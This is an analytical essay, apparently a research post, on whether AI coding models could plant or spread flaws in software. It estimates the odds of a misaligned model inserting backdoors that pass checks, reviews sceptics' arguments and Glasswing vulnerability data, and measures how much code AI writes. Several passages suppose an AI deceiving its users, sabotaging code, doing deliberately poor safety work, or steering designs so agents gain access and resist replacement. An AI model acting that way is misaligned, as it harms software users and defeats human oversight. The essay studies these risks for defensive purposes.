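and so on through all six. Take some invented figures for one popular model family: 5% for the shared aim, 80% for work on code that matters, 50% for the skill, 30% for getting past checks, 80% for staying in use and 30% for later use. The product is 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. If the first figure were 25%, which is Carlsmith's estimate for scheming of any kind under his conditions, the result would be 0.72%. If it were 0.1%, the result would be about 1 in 35,000. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the aim.

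The more common mistake is to estimate each link separately and ignore what the earlier links imply, which can make the answer too low. Suppose the model is equally likely to be good or bad at covert action. A good one has a 90% chance of having the skill, a 55% chance of passing checks and a 55% chance of making later use possible. For a bad one, the figures are 10%, 5% and 5%. The averages are still 50%, 30% and 30%. But a model that has the skill is probably a good one, so its chance of passing checks is 50%, and if it passes, the chance of later use is about 55%. The whole chain then comes to 0.44%.

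It can also make the answer too high. Suppose half of the flaws the model might write are plain and half are obscure. The plain ones pass checks 5% of the time but are usable later 55% of the time, and the figures are reversed for the obscure ones. The averages are again 30% and 30%. But most of the flaws that pass are obscure, so the chance that a flaw that passes is usable later is only about 9%, and the probability of the whole chain comes to 0.04%.

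| How the links are related | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14% (about 1 in 700) |
| Covert ability raises three links together | 0.44% (about 1 in 230) |
| Flaws that pass checks are harder to use | 0.04% (about 1 in 2,300) |

The bottom two rows differ by a factor of ten, even though each of the six links has the same average in both.

Anthropic's August argument is vulnerable to the first of these mistakes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company divides the risk into known misalignment, pervasive unknown misalignment, and context-dependent unknown misalignment. For each, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that nothing would prevent. Several of these terms are low because Anthropic has seen no evidence of trouble, which is reassuring only if models cannot act covertly.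 If they can, several terms rise at once. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges this and rated the risk "low", although its claims taken at face value implied "very low".

A chain of this kind also covers only one route to harm. For instance, an outside attacker might find the planted flaw first and exploit it, in which case the harm wouldn't depend on a later model.

### Influence without a hidden flaw

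A model could also influence software through its choice of designs and defaults, without inserting a vulnerability. The insurer's developer asked for an upload feature and probably didn't say which storage service to use, how much to log, or whether a person should approve later changes to the system. Those choices are left to the model. A misaligned model might favour designs that give AI agents more access or make those agents harder to replace, and a vendor could train its model to favour the vendor's own products.

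Steering developers toward particular choices requires fewer things to go right than planting a backdoor. Each choice is defensible and in plain view, so it does not have to pass as a mistake, and nobody has to exploit it later. People also tend to leave such choices to the model, as Burtch's Kaggle contestants did. But steering gives much less influence. A backdoor can let someone shut a system down, while a favoured default mostly creates dependence, which the firm can see and reverse with some effort.

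It is also difficult to tell when steering is misaligned. A model may recommend a storage service without any aim, simply because its training data mentioned that service often. Steering most resembles the pathway in Anthropic's pilot report where a model does deliberately poor work across safety research through many small, easy acts. Monitoring individual acts gave only weak reassurance about that pathway. But a preference strong enough to matter across thousands of projects should show up in statistics, and researchers can look for it by giving several models the same task and comparing their choices.

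## The case that the danger is overstated

A sceptic can accept that AI models make mistakes, and that a few companies supply most of the models, and still doubt that this adds much to the risks software already had. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue for a general version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Applied to code, the sceptical case consists of four claims:

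- Counts of AI-written code overstate its importance, because much of it goes into new or personal projects.
- Buyers can switch between models, so no developer has a lasting hold on their software.
- The right comparison is with human programmers, who also write flawed code and occasionally betray their employers.
- AI finds and repairs flaws faster than it adds them.

### Where AI-written code ends up

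A hundred pull requests opened by a coding agent in a hobby project add to GitHub's count of agent work, but they don't raise the risk to critical infrastructure such as the power grid. About 55% of commits since June 2026 came from new repositories, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's summary of GitHub's annual Octoverse report, though companies also start new products in new repositories. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* found that less than 1% of commits to 15 critical open-source projects in the first half of the year carried an AI marker, though that figure leaves out unmarked AI work.

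Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also slow adoption.

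The argument is weaker for code than for medical predictions. A hospital has to decide to adopt a tool that predicts sepsis, but AI-written code can reach the hospital in a routine update to software it already runs. So the hospital's caution protects it only if its suppliers, and their suppliers, are cautious too.

GitHub's data give the slow-diffusion claim some support. In a sample of public repositories that GitHub sorted by industry, over 40% of those in health care, mining and agriculture mentioned AI, but agents had written less than 3% of the pull requests. The sample goes back to 2022, though, before coding agents were common, and it leaves out private repositories, where hospitals probably keep most of their code. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rejects the general claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly.

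### Buyers who can leave

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to punish unsafe products, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and later shut down or sold their self-driving businesses. Customers could leave an unsafe coding model even more easily. Of the GitHub Copilot users who chose their own model in September 2026, 61% used more than one, @IT reports.

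Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Markets did not make social media companies careful, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm, whereas people can usually tell which company made a car that crashed. Insecure code seems closer to the social media case. The insurer might discover the missing permission check two years later, after several people and models have edited the same file, and never learn which model left it out. Switching to another model would also leave the old model's code in place.

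They also make an exception for a company so large that it could do catastrophic damage before the market could correct it. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes widespread data loss. This is one reason they favour decentralisation, so they partly agree with people who worry about monoculture on the question of concentration.

### Human authors and human insiders

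Software had many vulnerabilities before AI wrote any of it. Humans introduced Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use, and presumably most of the thousands of flaws that AI models found in widely used open-source projects in 2026. Showing that AI-written code is more dangerous therefore requires evidence that it has more flaws than human-written code, or worse ones. At least one comparison favored human code. New Relic, a monitoring company, found nearly twice as many critical runtime issues from AI-generated code as from peer-reviewed human code, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026).

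Sceptics can make the same comparison for sabotage. Jia Tan, who put the backdoor into xz, was an insider by the time it mattered, and firms have always had to employ people whose loyalty they cannot verify. They manage this mostly by limiting what any one person can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar limits for AI systems:

- Least privilege, which means giving an AI system only the access its task requires.
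- Auditing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.
- Fail-safes that put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong.
- Formal verification, a mathematical check that critical code meets its specification.

They do not want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

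An AI model is in some ways easier to supervise than an employee. A firm can log every command an agent runs, and the model's developer can test the same model thousands of times and examine its internals, as Narayanan and Kapoor mention. But these advantages help only if firms use them. An agent on a programmer's laptop often has all of the programmer's permissions, although the principle of least privilege would give it only those its task requires.

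The comparison with insiders also leaves out that one model works at many firms. Suppose 1,000 firms employ 20 programmers each, and 1 programmer in 10,000 would plant a backdoor. On average, two firms would have such a programmer, and more than ten would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose all 1,000 firms instead use one model, which would plant a backdoor at every firm if it were misaligned. If the chance of misalignment is 0.2%, the average is again two firms, but a misaligned model would affect all 1,000. The sceptic therefore needs that chance to be below 0.2%, or lower still if harm grows faster than the number of firms. These figures are invented, and a real misaligned model might act at only a few firms, which would strengthen the sceptic's case.

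Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to putting a number on misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the risk negligible in the meantime, and astronomers kept measuring YR4 because a 2% chance was high enough to matter.

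Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident that organisations will catch bad models early, since a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. This process can catch a model that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally, but it is less likely to catch one that behaves well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve. The AI Futures Project disputes their views that control is enough without alignment and that speculative risks deserve a lower priority.

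### What AI has found and repaired

Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving defenders powerful AI often improves their position, because defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they cite fuzzers as a precedent. These tools feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, and have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, yet fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool.

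Attackers have other advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several for each side. Defenders outnumber attackers, and attacks take time. But attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need only one success, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems reliable.

The largest body of evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers did. The project used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. About 50 partner organisations used the model on their own software, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

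Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the open-source scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. The model had therefore overrated the severity of nearly a third of the confirmed flaws.

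Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said this was because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 patched by the same date.

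The totals were much larger by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, from the Italian outlet Punto Informatico, adds that the partner data came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had been released.

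Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the public ledger where Anthropic records its open-source findings. He published counts in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and in November, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) has the newest figures.

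| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May (Anthropic) | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| May (Cloud Security Alliance) | All flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September (Garrity) | All open-source candidates | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| October (Punto Informatico) | Flaws found by 33 partners and Anthropic | about 135,000 | over 9,300 | about 7% |
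| Early November (VulnCheck) | All open-source candidates | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Late November (EconoTimes) | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The patch rates below 1% are unfair to maintainers, because they include thousands of candidates that nobody had checked or reported. The ledger also seems to omit many repairs. Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. But even on the most favourable count, maintainers had patched only about one flaw in seven.

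Outsiders can't check much of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, is openly unimpressed by the project. He notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This could mean that most of the flaws weren't useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed them first.

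Organisations can fix flaws faster in code they own. When Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on its Firefox 150 browser, it discovered 271 vulnerabilities and repaired them. With an older Claude model, it had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Anthropic also reports that companies patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool that scans their own code, and it attributes open-source projects' slower pace to their reliance on volunteers. Ownership doesn't explain everything, though, since most of the flaws in the October count came from partners and only about 7% of that count had been patched.

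Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 covered in his account, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. So the project had accepted only six of the 25 reports it had ruled on, far below the 90.6% accuracy that Anthropic reported in May. Curl is only one project, and the May figure covers only flaws the model rated as serious. But Anthropic had by then begun sending some maintainers reports that no human had checked, so those maintainers had to sort the real flaws from the false ones themselves.

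Ordinary automation is repairing a lot of software too. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, is not an AI model. @IT reports that developers merged more than 30 million of its pull requests in the year to September 2026, and that updates that reduce known vulnerabilities came at about twice the 2025 pace. That is reassuring about old flaws, but merged pull requests of all kinds had more than tripled in two years, so the repairs may only have kept up with the growth in code.

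### From a found flaw to a safer system

A discovery makes software safer only after several other things have happened:

flaws removed from use = candidates found × share that are real × share patched × share of users who install the patch

Suppose a model finds 1,000 candidate flaws, 90% are real, maintainers patch 12% of those, and half of users install each patch. Maintainers then produce 108 patches, which has the same effect as removing 54 flaws for every user. If a better model finds 10,000 candidates but maintainers still have time for only 108 patches, users are no safer. Something like this happened between September and November, when Anthropic's ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 recorded fixes.

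AI can help write patches, as it did in DARPA's 2025 competition, but people still have to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic's initial funding went mostly to finding flaws rather than validating them. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* puts the commitment at up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations.

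Users then have to install the patch. Developers downloaded versions of Log4j with the Log4Shell flaw 42 million times in 2025, years after a repaired version came out, according to Sonatype (2026), which sells tools for managing dependencies. Many of these were probably repeat downloads by automated build systems, which would put the number of systems at risk far below 42 million. Sonatype also tested whether AI could choose the upgrades. When GPT-5 had no access to current information, 27.8% of the component versions it recommended did not exist, so they could not fix any flaw. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

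The delay matters more when attackers have similar models. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic already has serious reports that remain unpublished after more than 90 days. It expects fixes to take longest in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and will agree separate timetables for those cases.

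Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They note that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk without more investment. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI, the benefits may go mainly to rich and competent institutions, while abandoned packages and small teams stay exposed.

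None of these figures show how many flaws AI adds, so they can't establish that AI removes flaws faster than it adds them. They are also weak evidence about flaws in AI-written code, because humans probably wrote most of the code that Glasswing searched. A model that finds many human mistakes could still miss the kinds that models in its own family tend to make. The 90.6% figure is the share of reported flaws that were real, so it doesn't show what share of real flaws the model missed.

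The same model family may well end up both writing code and checking it for flaws. According to Help Net Security, GitHub's coding agent has checked its own work since October 2025, partly with CodeQL, a conventional scanner, and partly by reviewing its own changes. GitHub also offers a separate AI scan for flaws in business logic, such as the insurer's missing check, but a scan by the model family that wrote the code could have the same blind spot.

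## How much code AI now writes

Published figures for the share of code that AI writes range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because they count different things. Suppose the insurer's coding agent writes 400 lines for the upload feature and the developer then rewrites 100 of them. The work reaches the project as one pull request with four commits, and only the first commit names the agent as co-author. AI's share of this feature is 100% by pull requests that an agent started, 25% by commits that name an agent, and 75% by lines. If the developer had turned off the agent's co-author credit, the share by commits would be zero for the same code.

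### Pull requests on GitHub

Agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October. They started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. The report's activity totals generally cover both public and private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and @IT adds that GitHub excluded spam, its own staff and any bots it could identify.

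GitHub counted a pull request if it could detect that an agent had produced the first draft. This count doesn't measure lines of code, and GitHub treats the agent use it detects as a minimum (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

GitHub may be missing some agents' pull requests. If the 110 million it detected in September were just over 40% of that month's total, then as many as 165 million showed no detectable sign of an agent. The same calculation for March gives about 90 million. Developers may have become busier, but some of the increase is probably agent work that GitHub didn't detect.

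Agents open a high share of pull requests, and projects merge most of them. In September, projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the others, @IT reports. In February, the agents' rate was 83%, slightly below that of the others. But merging is easy when the developer owns the project and nobody else works on it, so these rates reflect how much agent work people keep more than how good it is.

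AI coding assistants are used across different kinds of software. GitHub detected AI involvement in about 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, and in about 21–34% of those in Java, C# and C++, which are common in banking and industrial systems.

GitHub has an interest in a high number because it sells a coding assistant, so an outside check is useful. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which samples pull requests in public repositories, found that 32.5% carried an agent's mark in data up to 27 September. It estimates some of the activity of one tool, Codex, from the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens. Still, its finding of about a third in public repositories makes GitHub's figure of over 40% for the whole site believable.

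Older counts are harder to reconcile. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts AI pull requests at about 4 million in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026, which fits the later figures well. But Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported growth from 83,000 to only 2.3 million over ten months, according to ETN's *Microsoftin data*. It also counted 380 million pushes (uploads of one or more commits) in the first quarter of 2026, far fewer than GitHub's later totals imply. Microsoft probably counted a smaller set of repositories.

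### Why the commit totals are a poor guide

GitHub's commit totals appear to show an even larger increase. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported nearly 1 billion commits for the year, and the 2026 edition reports 34.3 billion. These figures suggest that activity grew about 35-fold.

Commits grew about 2.7-fold in a year when both years are counted the same way. GitHub recalculated the earlier years for the 2026 edition, and Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) lists the new totals as 10.0 billion commits for 2024 and 12.9 billion for 2025. According to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*, the 2025 edition covered September 2024 to August 2025 and, unless otherwise noted, only public repositories. Its unit was also unclear, because GitHub described the same 986 million as both pushes and commits.

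From GitHub's rate of 275 million commits a week in early 2026, DonanımHaber projected 14 billion for the year and mistakenly called this a roughly 14-fold increase. In fact, 14 billion would have been an increase of about 9% over the recalculated 2025 total.

Even consistent commit counts are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports 1.4 billion commits for April 2026, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. The world probably didn't write two and a half times as much software in September as in August. An agent can commit after every small step, so the count depends partly on how finely it divides its work. Counts of merged pull requests are steadier. The recalculation raised the 2025 total only slightly, from about 519 million to 538 million, and the count for 2026 reached 1.3 billion.

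### Detecting AI code that carries no mark

The counts based on marks cannot find code that a developer copied from a chat window or accepted from an autocomplete tool. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in the code itself. They trained a program, called a classifier, to tell AI-written Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) from human-written ones.

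The researchers trained the classifier on functions written by humans and by AI. Most of the human functions dated from 2018, before capable AI models existed. The researchers added some later ones because programming style changes, and the classifier might otherwise have mistaken a recent style for AI. To get the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a function from that description. A single model would have kept its version too close to the original. Because the human and AI versions did much the same job, the classifier had to learn how AI writes code rather than what people ask it to write.

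The classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on functions outside its training data. This means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time.

Daniotti and colleagues then applied it to 31 million functions from public projects between 2019 and the end of 2024. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors in December 2024. Their estimates for other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China, where many programmers use a different hosting site. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, the US share is 29%.

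These data end before coding agents came into wide use, which Robbes and colleagues date to the first half of 2025, so the 29% comes from a period of autocomplete tools and chat windows. Comparing it with GitHub's 40% doesn't show how fast AI use has grown, because the 29% is a share of functions and the 40% is a share of pull requests.

A classifier can also err in both directions, and its errors matter more when AI use is low. The share of functions that it flags is

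share flagged = s × d + (1 − s) × f

where s is the true AI share, d is the share of AI functions it detects and f is the share of human functions it flags by mistake. Suppose d is 90% and f is 5% (invented figures). If AI really wrote 30% of the functions, the classifier would flag 30.5%, which is nearly right. But if AI wrote only 5%, it would flag 9.25%, almost twice the truth. A researcher who knows d and f can correct for this, but both may drift. A classifier that learned from older models may miss the work of newer ones, and programmers who read a lot of AI code may start to write like it.

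In the same study, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 28%. The maintainers of critical packages are probably closer to the experienced group.

### Commits that declare AI help

RedMonk's figure of under 1% for critical open-source projects comes from about 24,000 commits to fifteen projects that many people contribute to or rely on. The selection deliberately favored projects written in C and included only those that had been on GitHub throughout, which ruled out xz and the database PostgreSQL. Two projects accounted for 73% of the marked commits, and almost half of the fifteen had none.

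The rate is higher in a larger sample of 5,682 GitHub repositories, which host the most depended-on packages of sixteen registries. Explicit AI markers appeared on 0.48% of their commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026, and the rate for the first half of 2026 was 4.13%. The same detection rules give about 1% for RedMonk's fifteen projects, so the choice of projects explains most of the difference. Large, old C projects use (or declare) less AI than the newer, often company-run projects that are also among the most depended-on.

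Most repositories active during the year had no marked commits, and ten repositories accounted for about 41% of all marked commits. Much of the rise came in February and March 2026, when the co-author line of a single tool, Claude Code, became far more common. From March to July, the monthly rate stayed at around 5%.

Nobody knows how much AI work goes undeclared, but instruction files for coding agents suggest that some does. Of the same repositories, 353 contained such a file, and 125 of those had no commit marked as AI work all year. Some of these projects may have added the file and never used an agent, but others probably use agents with the signature turned off.

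RedMonk argues that its figures can only be too low. That's right for the number of commits in which AI took part, but the figures could overstate how much code AI wrote, because a commit gets the same marker whether AI wrote all of it or one line. However, Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than commits by humans alone, so counting commits rather than lines probably understates AI's share as well.

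Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for instruction files, co-author lines and other traces of more than 50 agents. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. A single trace was enough to count a project, so these figures don't measure how much of the code agents wrote. Adoption was higher among younger projects, but otherwise larger and more mature projects adopted agents about as often as smaller ones. This suggests that serious projects don't avoid agents, though they may use them for only a small part of the work.

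AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author in a million open-source repositories rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. These repositories are a much wider group than the critical packages, although AI World calls the code critical.

For the misalignment argument, the number of AI-assisted commits may matter more than their share. Its second link requires models to work on important code, and the repositories behind critical packages took in more than 17,000 commits marked as AI-assisted in the year to July 2026, while the xz backdoor needed eight commits. The monoculture argument depends more on the share, because a flaw that models share can only be as widespread as the code they write.

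### What companies report about their own code

Companies can see their private code, so they can judge better than outsiders how much of it AI wrote. Daniotti and colleagues noted in 2025 that their US estimate of around 30% was close to what Microsoft and Google claimed for their own coding. Google has since said that AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges.

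What "written by AI" means varies from one statement to another:

- **New code (Google).** This is what programmers have added recently, and it leaves out all the older code that is still running. The phrase doesn't settle whether a line still counts as AI-written after an engineer has edited it, or whether a short autocomplete suggestion counts in the same way as a file that an agent wrote alone.
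- **Merged code (Anthropic).** Drafts that the company threw away don't count. Internal tools, tests and experiments may well count, even if no customer ever runs them.
- **Accepted suggestions (Meta).** An earlier study of Meta's assistant CodeCompose, which Robbes and colleagues cite, reported that it generated 8% of the company's code and that programmers accepted 22% of its suggestions. A tool of this kind can log each suggestion that a programmer accepts, but the programmer may delete it a minute later.

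Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, which is a reason to treat high numbers from them on AI-written code with some caution. They are also unusual, because engineers at an AI company have early access to its best models and probably use them far more than programmers at a power company do.

AI can write most of a firm's new code and still have written only a small share of the software the firm runs. Suppose a firm has 10 million lines of human-written code and adds 1 million lines a year, 75% of them written by AI. If it deletes nothing, AI will have written about 7% of its code after one year and 25% after five.

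Vendors such as Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, can see the private repositories of many firms at once. Their data cover code that the public counts miss, but they are weaker evidence. Firms that pay to measure their engineers' use of AI probably use more of it than other firms. Vendors also decide what counts as AI work, and outsiders can't reproduce their figures.

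### Why 40% and 5% can both be right

| Unit and source | Population | How AI work is detected | Date | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (GitHub) | Public and private repositories on GitHub | Signs that an agent wrote the first draft | September 2026 | Over 40% | Too low, as some agents leave no sign |
| Pull requests (Amplifying) | Sample of public repositories | Agent marks | To 27 September 2026 | 32.5% | Too low |
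| Pull requests (AI World) | 1 million open-source repositories | Agent as co-author | May 2026 | 10% | Too low |
| Commits | 5,682 repositories behind critical packages | Explicit AI markers | July 2026 | 5.32% | Too low, by an unknown amount |
| Commits (RedMonk) | 15 widely used projects | Explicit AI markers | First half of 2026 | Under 1% | Too low, and mostly about C projects |
| Projects (Robbes and colleagues) | 128,018 GitHub projects | Files and marks that agents leave | February 2026 | 22.20–28.66% | Far too high if read as a share of code |
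| Python functions (Daniotti and colleagues) | US contributors to public projects | Classifier | December 2024 | 30.1% | Could be either way, and predates agents |
| New code (Google) | The company's own code | Company's own count | 2026 | 75% | Unknown |
| Merged code (Anthropic) | The company's own code | Company's own count | 2026 | Over 80% | Unknown |

Part of the gap between GitHub's 40% and the 5% for critical packages exists because the figures are from different dates. If the share of agent-started pull requests on GitHub grew at a steady rate from March to September, it was about 30% in July, the month the 5.32% figure covers. But growth picked up around June, so the July share may have been lower.

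Most of the rest probably comes from differences in where the work happens. In May, on the same assumption, agents started about 23% of pull requests across GitHub and 10% of those in AI World's open-source repositories. They accounted for about 5% of commits to critical packages. The share is lower for software that more people depend on, although the last figure counts commits rather than pull requests.

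GitHub's overall figure would barely change with agents' share of the work in critical packages, because those packages are such a small part of the site. In the 2025 edition, private repositories accounted for 81.5% of all contributions, according to @IT. Suppose 1% of pull requests go to critical packages, and agents start 5% of those and 40.4% of all the others. Agents would then start about 40% of pull requests overall. That total would still be about 40% if they started none of the pull requests to critical packages, and about 41% if they started all of them.

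Counting undeclared AI-assisted commits could considerably narrow the gap between critical packages and GitHub as a whole. If half of the AI-assisted commits to critical packages carry a marker, the true share in July was about 11%. If only one in six does, the share was about 32%, which matches the figure for GitHub as a whole, although that figure would also rise if it were corrected for undetected agents. One in six seems low for projects that work in public, but nobody has measured the actual proportion.

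The sceptics are right that the headline figure overstates AI's visible role in critical packages, by a factor of about six in July. There is less evidence that this role will stay small. The marked share in those packages grew elevenfold in a year, then levelled off from March while the share in the rest of GitHub kept rising. The data end in July, before the largest jump in GitHub's overall activity, so it's too early to say whether the levelling off will last.

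### What would measure the code that actually runs

No source measures how much production code, the code that runs for real users, AI writes across firms. The necessary information is split among different companies. The vendor of a coding tool can log what its model wrote, but often can't see whether the customer kept it. The customer's repository shows which code was kept, but usually not which lines came from a model. GitHub can see many repositories, but not code hosted elsewhere, and it generally can't tell which code is running.

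Much of the evidence is also lost before release. Co-author lines may disappear when a project combines several commits into one, and the finished build usually has no record of who wrote each line. So the insurer can't tell from a supplier's finished update how much of it came from a model.

A proper measurement would start in the coding tool, which would record the lines that a model wrote and the model's name. The record would have to stay with those lines through later edits and merges, up to the release. A neutral body, such as a statistics office, could then draw a random sample of firms, including those that don't think of themselves as users of AI, and add up the results:

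AI share of running code = sum of (lines × AI share × copies running) ÷ sum of (lines × copies running)

with one term in each sum for every component. Weighting by the number of copies makes an enormous difference. A logging component with 10,000 lines that runs on a million servers counts ten thousand times as much as a program with a million lines that runs on one. Under this measure, a modest AI share in critical packages could outweigh a very high share in hobby projects.

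That would take years to set up, but easier steps would help in the meantime. GitHub could break down its 40% by public and private repositories, by the age of the repository and by the number of programs that depend on it. Researchers could also ask maintainers of critical packages, in confidence, whether AI helped with particular recent commits. Comparing the answers with the markers would show what share of AI work goes undeclared. A random sample of about 400 AI-assisted commits would be enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points, if the maintainers answered honestly. The same commits could be used to test a new classifier trained on code from the models of 2026.

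## How few model families write and review that code

The signature on an AI-assisted commit usually names the tool, such as Claude Code or Copilot, but often omits the model. Many tools run models from several developers, so a ranking of tools doesn't show how model families rank. This matters because the arguments about shared flaws and shared aims are mostly about model families.

### Tools, models and families

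Suppose three programmers at the insurance company each add a feature to the website. One uses Cursor with the model Claude Opus 5.5, another uses GitHub Copilot with the same model, and the third uses Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. Their code comes from three tools and two models, but only one model family, Claude. If the first programmer switches to a GPT model, she will still be using Cursor, but her code will come from a different family.

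Problems spread differently at each layer. A security hole in a tool's harness affects everyone who uses that tool, whichever model they chose. A flaw from a model's training affects everyone who uses the model, in any tool that offers it, and perhaps users of the family's other models too. A dispute between two companies can cut off one tool's access to one model family, while the tool still works with other models and the family remains available in other tools.

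Some companies own both a coding tool and a model family. Anthropic makes Claude Code and Claude, and OpenAI makes Codex and GPT. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026 and agreed to buy Cursor in June. SpaceX said it and Cursor had already been training a model together for months (Fortune, 2026). Cursor has since changed its name to Grok Build, but it still offers models from other developers.

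### What signatures can prove

The 5,682 repositories behind critical packages are the best evidence of who writes code that many others depend on. In the year to July 2026, their commits contained 17,392 credits to an AI tool or model.

| Credited | Share of credits | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 57.4% | Claude, almost certainly |
| GitHub Copilot | 27.9% | Not stated |
| Claude or Anthropic, with no tool named | 6.5% | Claude |
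| Cursor | 4.4% | Not stated |
| Codex | 1.4% | GPT, almost certainly |
| OpenAI or GPT, with no tool named | 0.7% | GPT |
| Everything else | 1.7% | Various |

If Claude Code ran only Claude models, the Claude family accounts for at least about 64% of the credits. If every Copilot and Cursor credit also came from a Claude model, its share is about 96%. By the same method, GPT's share is between 2% and 34%.

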